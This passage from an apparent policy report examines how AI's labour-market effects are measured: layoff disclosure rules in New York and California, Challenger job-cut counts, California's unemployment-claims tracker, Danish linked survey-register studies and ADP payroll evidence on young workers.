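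Better questions can measure the depth of AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative survey to study how workers use generative AI in their jobs. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October 2026, combines a survey with in-depth interviews and covers how often firms use AI, how many of their staff use it and what they spend on it. Longer questionnaires like these are harder to repeat every two weeks.

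AI's effect on productivity is even harder to measure. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census supplement, firms that used AI more broadly also tended to be doing better commercially, but successful firms have more money to spend on AI, so the survey doesn't show which came first. Highfill and Samuels tried to link firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–2018 to later changes in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, the researchers found no statistically significant relative decline in labour's contribution to growth. Those firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and industry-level data can't show what happened inside individual firms.

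The adoption rate does not measure harm. A rental agency whose AI system wrongly rejects tenants counts the same as a restaurant that uses AI to translate its menu. The agency might not know about the wrongful rejections, and the rejected tenants do not receive the survey. The survey is even less able to detect emotional dependence on chatbots, because the Bureau asks employers about their businesses, and people mostly form these attachments in their own time.

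## Counting job losses attributed to AI

The Census Bureau's extra questions on AI recorded how many firms thought it had reduced their headcount, but not how many jobs were lost. New York and California have tried to get closer to a count. New York asks employers that announce a large layoff whether technology contributed to it. California instead looks at which occupations people held before they claimed unemployment benefits. A private company, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, keeps a running total of announced job cuts, which news reports often quote.

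### New York's checkbox

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires American employers to warn the authorities before a mass layoff. New York's stricter version applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, as Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. It requires notice at least 90 days before the layoff, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

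In March 2025 New York's Department of Labor added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The department asks employers that tick it to name the technology. Over the next year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, the National Law Review reports. The companies that left the box empty include Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

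It is surprising that none of New York's 160 companies ticked the box on the form. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers across the country blamed AI for about 5% of their publicly announced job cuts. If 5% of the 160 companies had done the same, eight would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because a few large companies may account for most of the cuts blamed on AI. But the form's question also covers every other kind of automation, which should have made ticks more common.

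The wording may be part of the problem. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that the box will achieve little until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. A bank that buys an AI system in January, reorganises a department in June and cuts 80 posts in December could honestly attribute the cuts to the reorganisation.

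### Laws that ask for more

Other states have followed New York. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, also uses layoff notices to find out whether AI or other technology caused a reduction in staff. California's Senate Bill 951, signed on 30 September, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, but it leaves the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Once the law takes effect in July 2027, the state's Employment Development Department must publish a quarterly summary of job losses from technology, which New York's rule does not require.

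U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them for the public. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The legislation had not become law by early December, Giella reports. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

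A federal requirement would cover far more employers than a state one, but it would still depend on each company's own explanation for its job cuts.

### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which companies pay to help the staff they lay off find new work. Every month it totals the job cuts that US employers have announced, by the reason they gave. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

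One of its figures, 112,713 job cuts blamed on AI, still appeared in headlines in October 2026. It covers January to July 2026, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes clear. The total had reached 142,393 by the end of November. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the total for all announced cuts, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data, gives the AI figure for November. Subtraction supplies the months in between:

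| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly figures are even more erratic. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for July, AI accounted for a third of announced cuts that month. Its share was about 3% in October and 28% in November. AI's real effect on employment is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. More likely, a handful of large companies made announcements in some months and not in others.

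The count also includes cuts that are only planned. In November Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in consumer products reached 16,807 that month, the most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states. If the November total includes the company's plan, cuts spread over four years were counted in a single month, and some of them may never happen.

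### Why employers over-report and under-report

An employer cutting jobs because of weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is reorganising around AI, because that sounds like a strategy. A company can also cut staff because of what it expects AI to do later. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that the companies citing AI in November were tying it to long-term plans for how they work. The publication Human Resources Director points out that the count reflects stated reasons and does not independently measure what caused each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, told the same publication that labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

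Job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. Some employers may therefore have started citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The total fell partly because government bodies announced 92% fewer cuts than the year before.

Companies have different incentives when they fill in a state form, because investors are not its main readers. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* gives two reasons why companies may not report AI layoffs on the form. Blaming AI risks bad publicity, and companies can take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology, which makes the link between a purchase and a layoff hard to trace even for someone inside the company. A company could therefore mention AI in a press release and leave the box on the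 form empty a week later. Neither source gives a reliable number, and averaging the two would not help because nobody knows how large either error is.

### How California's tracker works

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker uses administrative records of people who apply for unemployment insurance, and does not try to determine employers' motives for cutting jobs. The state's Employment Development Department built it with the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, and launched it in June 2026. California pays eligible workers who lose a job through no fault of their own up to half their previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks.

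People who apply for unemployment insurance in California pick their last occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) scores each occupation's exposure to AI and sorts the claims into high, moderate and low exposure. The high group includes software developers and customer service representatives, and the low group includes lorry drivers and nursing assistants. If AI were causing many layoffs, claims from the high group should rise faster than the others.

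The lab updates the tracker every month and breaks down the claims by age, education, gender, industry, ethnicity and region. It uses two exposure scores for each occupation, and they can differ sharply.

### Two ways to score an occupation

The *potential* score estimates what AI could do. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities took 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations and asked whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not. Human reviewers made the judgements, and ChatGPT broke ties. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on those that workers rate as important:

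potential score = sum of (task score × task importance) ÷ sum of task importance

The *observed* score measures what people do with Anthropic's Claude. It starts from the share of Claude conversations that involve each task, in logs from December 2024 and January 2025. If several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of that share, and the parts are added up for each occupation:

observed score = sum of (task's share of Claude use ÷ number of occupations with that task)

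In the technical appendix to the report, Hyman and colleagues work through an invented example with two occupations. An online merchant makes and records sales. A gambling cage operator, who exchanges chips for cash at a casino, does both and also logs phone calls.

| Task | Potential, merchant | Potential, cage operator | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record sales | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Make sales | 1 | 0.5 | 30% |
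| Log phone calls | – | 0 | 10% |

The merchant's potential score is 1, because AI could speed up everything in the job. The cage operator's three tasks are equally important, so its potential score is their average, (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5. For the observed score, both occupations get half of the first two shares, or 30% + 15% = 45%. The cage operator also gets the whole 10% for phone calls, for a total of 55%. The cage operator's potential score is therefore half the merchant's, but its observed score is higher.

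This happens because the observed score divides up a fixed total. It gives an occupation's share of all Claude use, and says nothing about how much of the occupation's work AI does. An occupation with many workers, many tasks or many Claude subscribers gets a higher score than a small one whose members use AI just as intensively. The real scores differ a great deal:

| Occupation | Potential score | Observed score |
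|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100% | 0.36% |
| Proofreaders | 97.5% | 0.04% |
| Computer programmers | 95% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |

The 6.16% for programmers partly reflects Claude's popularity among them. A telephone operator whose employer installed a rival company's voice system would still have an observed score of zero. Across all occupations, the two scores correlate moderately (0.55).

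The claims records also use an older and much coarser list of occupations than the scores do, so the researchers had to merge scores, weighting each occupation by the number of Californians who worked in it in 2021. One category, "computing and account-recording occupations", combines insurance policy clerks (potential score 0.83), stock clerks (0.18) and sports referees (0.31). Everyone in it gets 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.49 for high exposure. A claim from a warehouse worker who stacked shelves can therefore count as coming from an AI-exposed occupation.

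The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* defines the high group as the occupations in the top quarter of scores. Between 2023 and 2025, this group accounted for 30% of unemployment claims on the potential measure and 38% on the observed one. These shares differ from a quarter because some occupations produce far more claims than others. The observed list probably contains more large occupations, which generate many conversations with Claude and many claims. The two monthly totals therefore cover different sets of occupations, and the change in each over time is more informative than its level.

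### What the tracker has found

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026. On the potential measure, the high group's share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017–2019 to 30.3% in 2023–2025, an increase they did not consider statistically significant. The result held when they replaced Anthropic's early 2025 data with a newer version from March 2026.

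Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still about 16,000 in May 2026, almost a quarter above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in occupations with low exposure rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed higher than in the rest of California.

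Claims from exposed occupations also rose in professional services, which include many software developers, and in the information sector. These claims have since returned to their earlier level in the information sector, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss*.

The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for the first part of these increases. Claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have rebuilt their work around it and technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. The average exposure of Bay Area claims also began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues attribute the 2023 rise mostly to the aftermath of the pandemic, but they find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026.

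The statistical comparisons between exposed and less exposed workers are presented as accounting, not as estimates of AI's effect. They use only one total per group per month, so there was no way to calculate a margin of error. Determining whether AI caused the changes requires other data and methods.

The latest update, in November 2026, covers claims from October. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives three-month averages, adjusted for the season:

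| Measure | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure, high group | 50,500 | 49,800 | −1.3% |
| Observed exposure, high group | 65,800 | 64,500 | −2.0% |

The lab considered both changes within the range of recent fluctuations, as it had for each of the previous three months. Seasonal adjustment affects these figures. In September, the unadjusted average on the potential measure fell by 4.4%, while adjusted claims rose modestly.

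### A test on six employers

Hyman and colleagues also checked whether the tracker could detect layoffs that companies had attributed to AI. They chose six large employers that had announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 and took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices. They then counted the unemployment claims from those employers' former staff in the ten weeks before and after each date.

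Before the layoffs, workers leaving the six employers filed about 100 unemployment claims a week in total, reflecting ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimated that about 58% of the affected workers claimed within ten weeks. This matters because well-paid graduates might have been expected not to claim.

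Hyman and colleagues conclude that the tracker is sensitive enough to detect AI-driven job loss, but their test shows only that people from exposed occupations file claims when a large employer lays them off. They chose employers whose announcements blamed AI, and those announcements have the same weakness as the Challenger count. A software company that lost its biggest customer and laid off 500 developers would have produced the same jump in claims from the same occupations.

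The test was also much easier than real use of the tracker. The researchers knew which employers to look at and when, whereas the public tracker shows only statewide totals and broad groups.

### How large a layoff would show

The 58% figure allows an estimate of how many layoffs it would take to move the statewide total. Suppose companies in California lay off 1,000 people from highly exposed occupations at once because of AI.

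- At 58%, they file 580 claims within ten weeks.
- Ten weeks is about 2.3 months, so that is roughly 250 claims a month.
- Highly exposed occupations already produce about 50,000 claims a month on the potential measure, so the total rises by 0.5%.

The total fell by 1.3% in October alone, and the lab saw nothing unusual in that. A layoff of 1,000 people would disappear in the ordinary variation. Larger layoffs look like this:

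| People laid off at once | Extra claims a month | Rise in the high group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 760 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

Only the last of these would stand out clearly from the changes of the past few months. The table probably overstates the tracker's ability to detect job losses, since the 58% comes from large, well-publicised layoffs, and people who lose their jobs in small layoffs may be less likely to claim. But a steady loss is easier to detect than a one-off loss. If 1,000 people lost their jobs to AI every month, claims would be about 580 a month higher for as long as this continued, and a lasting rise of 1.2% would eventually become visible.

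The same arithmetic shows that the tracker does not contradict the Challenger count. California employers announced about 20% of all US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. If they also made 20% of the cuts blamed on AI, that is about 28,000 jobs, or 2,600 a month. If every one of those announcements was truthful, and the jobs all disappeared immediately and were all in highly exposed occupations, they would add some 1,500 claims a month at the 58% rate. That is a 3% increase, which would leave the statewide line looking nearly flat. The absence of a surge rules out mass displacement through layoffs in California, but not displacement on the scale that companies have announced.

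Looking at smaller groups makes the tracker more sensitive. If all 1,000 people had bachelor's degrees, their 250 monthly claims would be 1.6% of the 16,000 from exposed graduates, three times the effect on the statewide total. But more comparisons also produce more peaks by chance, and with enough combinations of age, region and industry, some group will show a rise in any month.

Looking at individual employers, as the researchers did in their test, would be a better way to lower the limit. California will be able to do this routinely when Senate Bill 951 takes effect, because the department that receives unemployment claims will also collect employers' statements about AI. It could compare claims from companies that blame AI with claims from similar companies that do not. The law does not require this comparison, and its value would depend on whether Californian employers are more forthcoming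 than those in New York.

### People who never claim

Even in the six large layoffs, about 42% of workers did not claim unemployment benefits within ten weeks. Some people find another job quickly, some do not know that they can claim, some leave the workforce, and some are ineligible because of their immigration status. Self-employed people, including gig workers, are also ineligible, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI loses income without appearing in the tracker, although translators have one of the highest potential scores of any occupation, at 88%.

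Young workers are the most serious omission. Many have not worked long enough or earned enough to qualify, and the tracker's charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because the numbers are too small to be reliable. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase among younger claimants, which they thought unsurprising because many young workers do not qualify. Concern about AI and jobs has focused on junior staff, so the tracker is weakest for the workers who seem most likely to be affected early.

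It also counts only people who lose a job, and nobody can claim unemployment insurance for a job they were never offered. The call centre that stopped replacing agents who left would file no WARN notice, announce no cuts and cause no claims. New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would begin to fill this gap. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year how many people AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, how many jobs it had created and which posts they had chosen not to refill because of it. In late August 2026, its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

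Employers can hide an unfilled post more easily than a layoff, and managers may not know whether they would have filled the post without AI. With fourteen agents, the call centre would be too small to have to report unless it belonged to a larger company.

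## Finding out whether AI caused the changes in employment

Counts of layoffs or benefit claims show what happened to some workers, but to judge whether AI caused it, economists have to estimate what would have happened to the same workers without AI. They do this by looking for a comparison group that AI did not reach. The California tracker compares occupations by how much AI could affect them, but it has no data on which employers use AI. In Denmark, researchers have asked workers about their own and their employers' use of chatbots and linked the answers to state records of pay and hours.

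### A survey linked to state records

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people to take a survey, drawn from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, customer support staff, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 answered each time, and those in the second round came from 7,000 workplaces.

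The response rate was about 22%, twice that of the US Census Bureau's extra questions on AI. The researchers also knew more about the people who did not reply, because they had drawn the names from state registers. This let them check that respondents matched the wider population in age, pay and wealth. They randomly varied the reward for taking part, to test whether reluctant people differed from willing ones, and their findings held.

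A disguised version of each respondent's identity number links their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation for every job in Denmark since 2008.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

In the Danish data, people who used chatbots at work and whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than similar people in the same occupations who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Users without that encouragement earned about 4% more than the same comparison group. Chatbots may raise pay, or better-paid people may be more likely to use them.

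Humlum and Vestergaard separated these explanations with *difference in differences*, a method that compares how much each group changed over a period. Suppose that chatbot users earned 44,000 kroner a month in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 47,000 two years later, while non-users earned 40,000 and then 43,000.

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

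effect = (47,000 − 44,000) − (43,000 − 40,000) = 0

Users earn 4,000 kroner more at both the start and the end. The real gaps of 9% and 4% also existed before ChatGPT.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can prove this, but long records let researchers check whether the groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. Danish users' pay was already rising slightly faster than non-users', so the researchers also subtracted that difference in growth.

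### No detectable effect on pay or hours

The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release. The margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2%, or 800 kroner a month for someone earning 40,000. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, although the margins of error for single occupations are wide.

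One explanation is that 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, some of them new, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework that a chatbot had written. Users may also overestimate the time they save.

Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, the extra hours they worked in their latest occupation came to about 4% of a full-time job, and the earnings of those who switched had grown 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is useful evidence that the method can detect a change when there is one, but weaker evidence that chatbots helped people switch, since people learning a new job have more questions to ask a chatbot.

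The original 2025 version of the study, titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 revision rules out only effects larger than 2% and gives more weight to changes in tasks, but it reaches the same conclusion about pay and hours.

### Junior jobs in Denmark

The survey covered only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so comparing individuals leaves out people who had already lost such a job. To study employment, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. They used the registers to follow everyone who had worked there before ChatGPT, including people who had since left. Neither total hours nor the hours of these earlier staff changed differently between the two groups of workplaces.

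Denmark has lost junior jobs in several exposed occupations, as the United States has. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of around 8%. Employers that encouraged chatbots did not drive the fall. The estimates rule out an effect on their early-career share of more than a third of a point, and about 43% of workplaces encouraged use:

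0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

Encouragement could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

This is strong evidence about employers' policies but weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work. The study compares groups that use AI more with groups that use it less, because almost no group in these occupations uses none.

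### How the comparison can mislead

Difference in differences can go wrong in both directions. In these invented cases, a general slowdown would have cost each group 2% of its jobs:

| What happened | Group with more AI | Comparison group | Estimated effect | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cut jobs in the first group only | −8% | −2% | −6 points | −6 points |
| AI did nothing, but higher interest rates hit the first group harder | −8% | −2% | −6 points | 0 |
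| AI cut jobs equally in both groups | −8% | −8% | 0 | −6 points |

A software company that relies on borrowed money may stop hiring when loans become expensive, while a hospital keeps hiring. If software developers are also highly exposed to AI, comparing them with less exposed workers will make the effect of expensive loans look like an effect of AI. This is a real possibility because the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

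The main threat to the Danish result is that AI can affect firms that don't use it. A marketing agency that uses no AI could lose work because its clients now write their own adverts with a chatbot, or it could stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them. The study counts this agency in its comparison group, so either change would make AI look less harmful than it is.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. This is evidence against large effects on people in work, but it does not rule out hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, which the researchers suggest as one possible cause of the fall in junior jobs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite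 an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that remained in the data throughout. It divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure, mainly using the task ratings behind California's "potential" score.

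Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment of younger workers in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

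The headline figure was 13% in the first version, from August 2025, and 16% that November, and it is now 19%. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm, while the 19% is the simple ratio above. By that ratio, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in the next eleven months, rather than the six points between the first and latest headline figures.

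The new method also does less to rule out other causes. The older model allowed for cases where a firm cuts all its staff for reasons unrelated to AI, such as losing a customer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still report estimates that allow for this. These point in the same direction, but their precision depends on the sample and they are sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

The result also depends on whether the analysis adjusts for education. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, from about 18 points to 9. In a second sample, the decline shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. Another is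 that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

ADP's clients are not typical either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, though both sources show a large decline in office-based industries.

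### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues used state unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits. Groups more exposed to AI, such as computing and office work, are normally much less likely to claim than groups such as construction. That gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, when any effect of AI should have grown, the likelihood of claiming in the exposed groups levelled off.

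The researchers also tested whether interest rates could explain the changes. When they treated November 2022 as the start of AI's effect and ignored interest rates, exposed groups appeared to do much worse afterwards. Once they allowed exposed groups to respond differently to the central bank's interest rate, the extra effect after ChatGPT's release was no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They adjusted for estimates of how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates before 2020, and this hardly changed the decline among young workers (17.8 points instead of 17.9). Occupations that react strongly to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the researchers acknowledge that the older estimates mostly reflect industries that produce goods and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases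 affected office work.

Neither test is decisive. The country has a single central bank rate, which rose over much the same period as chatbots spread, so Frank and colleagues could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other. The later data fit their explanation less well, because interest rates levelled off and then fell while the gap in junior employment kept widening until at least June 2026.

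The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 because people could do the work from home. In the ADP data, young workers in those occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 came later and need an explanation. Remote work is one possible cause, since some economists think it has made firms less willing to hire inexperienced staff.

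The two studies also cover different people. Claims records miss most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet found a similar pattern in job postings, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022.

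### Why the mix of occupations looks normal

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the shares of the most vulnerable jobs should shrink. In October 2025 the lab reported that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and predated widespread use of AI, according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

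This is compatible with a sharp fall in junior jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022, which is under 6% of all workers. A 19% shortfall among them amounts to about 1% of the workforce, spread over many occupations. That would be hard to see in the overall mix of occupations, especially if employers kept experienced staff in the same ones. The lab's finding is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about the employment of workers in their early twenties.

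### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Newer studies have not ended the disagreement. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. They were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found that reduced hiring, not departures, explains the gap among young workers.

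The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research found the opposite pattern for unemployment. Since 2022, the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. Part of this conflict may come from whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate. Exposed workers usually have low unemployment, so the same rise in points is a larger percentage increase for them. A rise from 2% to 2.8% is a 40% increase, while a rise from 5% to 5.8% is a 16% increase. The studies may also use different rankings of occupations by exposure.

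Studies of graduates also differ. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, partly because that summer might be the first with enough AI use at work for an effect to show. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

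These two results can both be true. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less, and an average over all graduates dilutes any losses in a few subjects. Household surveys also include few people of any given age and occupation, so a moderate effect could go undetected.

The largest recent estimate relies on the weakest comparison. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. Because the estimate compares employment only with its past trend, any change since 2019 could have caused the gap. The researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

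### Exposure and adoption

Much of the dispute comes from what researchers compare and when their data end:

| Study | Groups compared | Outcome | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces in the same occupations, by use or encouragement of chatbots | Pay, hours and jobs | December 2024 |
| Frank and colleagues, main analysis | Broad occupational groups, by exposure | Unemployment claims | October 2025 |
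| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Detailed occupations, by exposure and age | Number of employees | June 2026 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | Unemployment | August 2026 |

Only the Danish researchers know who adopted AI. An occupation's exposure to AI is a poor substitute for this information, because employers of people in the same occupation behave differently. In Denmark, the 11 occupational categories explain only 10.6% of the variation in whether a worker's employer encourages chatbot use. A study based on exposure treats two law firms identically even if one has bought a chatbot for all its staff and the other has banned chatbots.

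The Danish and American findings on junior jobs therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, young people's employment in exposed occupations has weakened. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark, up to 2024, it weakened no more at employers that promoted chatbots. If the same were true in the United States, the decline would have to come from something that affects adopters and non-adopters alike, such as interest rates, changes in education or a general expectation that AI will do the work. The real conflicts are over when the American decline began and whether unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations.

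The Danish data are also the oldest, ending just before the rapid growth in agent tools that AISI's study recorded. An agent that drafts letters, files them and updates the records may leave a clerk with much less to do than a chatbot that only drafts them. The Danish null result therefore applies to chatbots as people used them in 2023 and 2024.

### What linked records make possible

ADP removes the names of its client firms before researchers see the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which firms use AI. They instead grouped American states by how much people there use Anthropic's Claude. The decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations was largest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. This is consistent with AI reducing employment, but those states probably differ from the rest in other ways, including how many technology companies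 they have.

Workers also leave the sample when they move to an employer outside it. If young programmers are moving from large companies to start-ups that do not use ADP, the data show job losses that did not occur. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal source would cover all employment at frequent intervals and include each worker's age and occupation. The Danish registers come close to this, and the survey adds data on AI use.

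Most of this work takes ordinary economic and statistical skill. Knowledge of AI matters mainly in choosing which occupations to study and writing the survey questions. It will matter more when those questions have to distinguish an agent that runs a process from a chatbot that answers queries.

Linked records take longer to produce results than payroll data. Humlum and Vestergaard published their revision 15 months after their data ended, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues published two months after theirs did. Future studies could avoid much of the 15-month delay because Statistics Denmark updates its employment records continuously. To study AI agents, researchers would need a new survey that asks which workplaces use them.

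## The UK AI Economics Institute and access to company data

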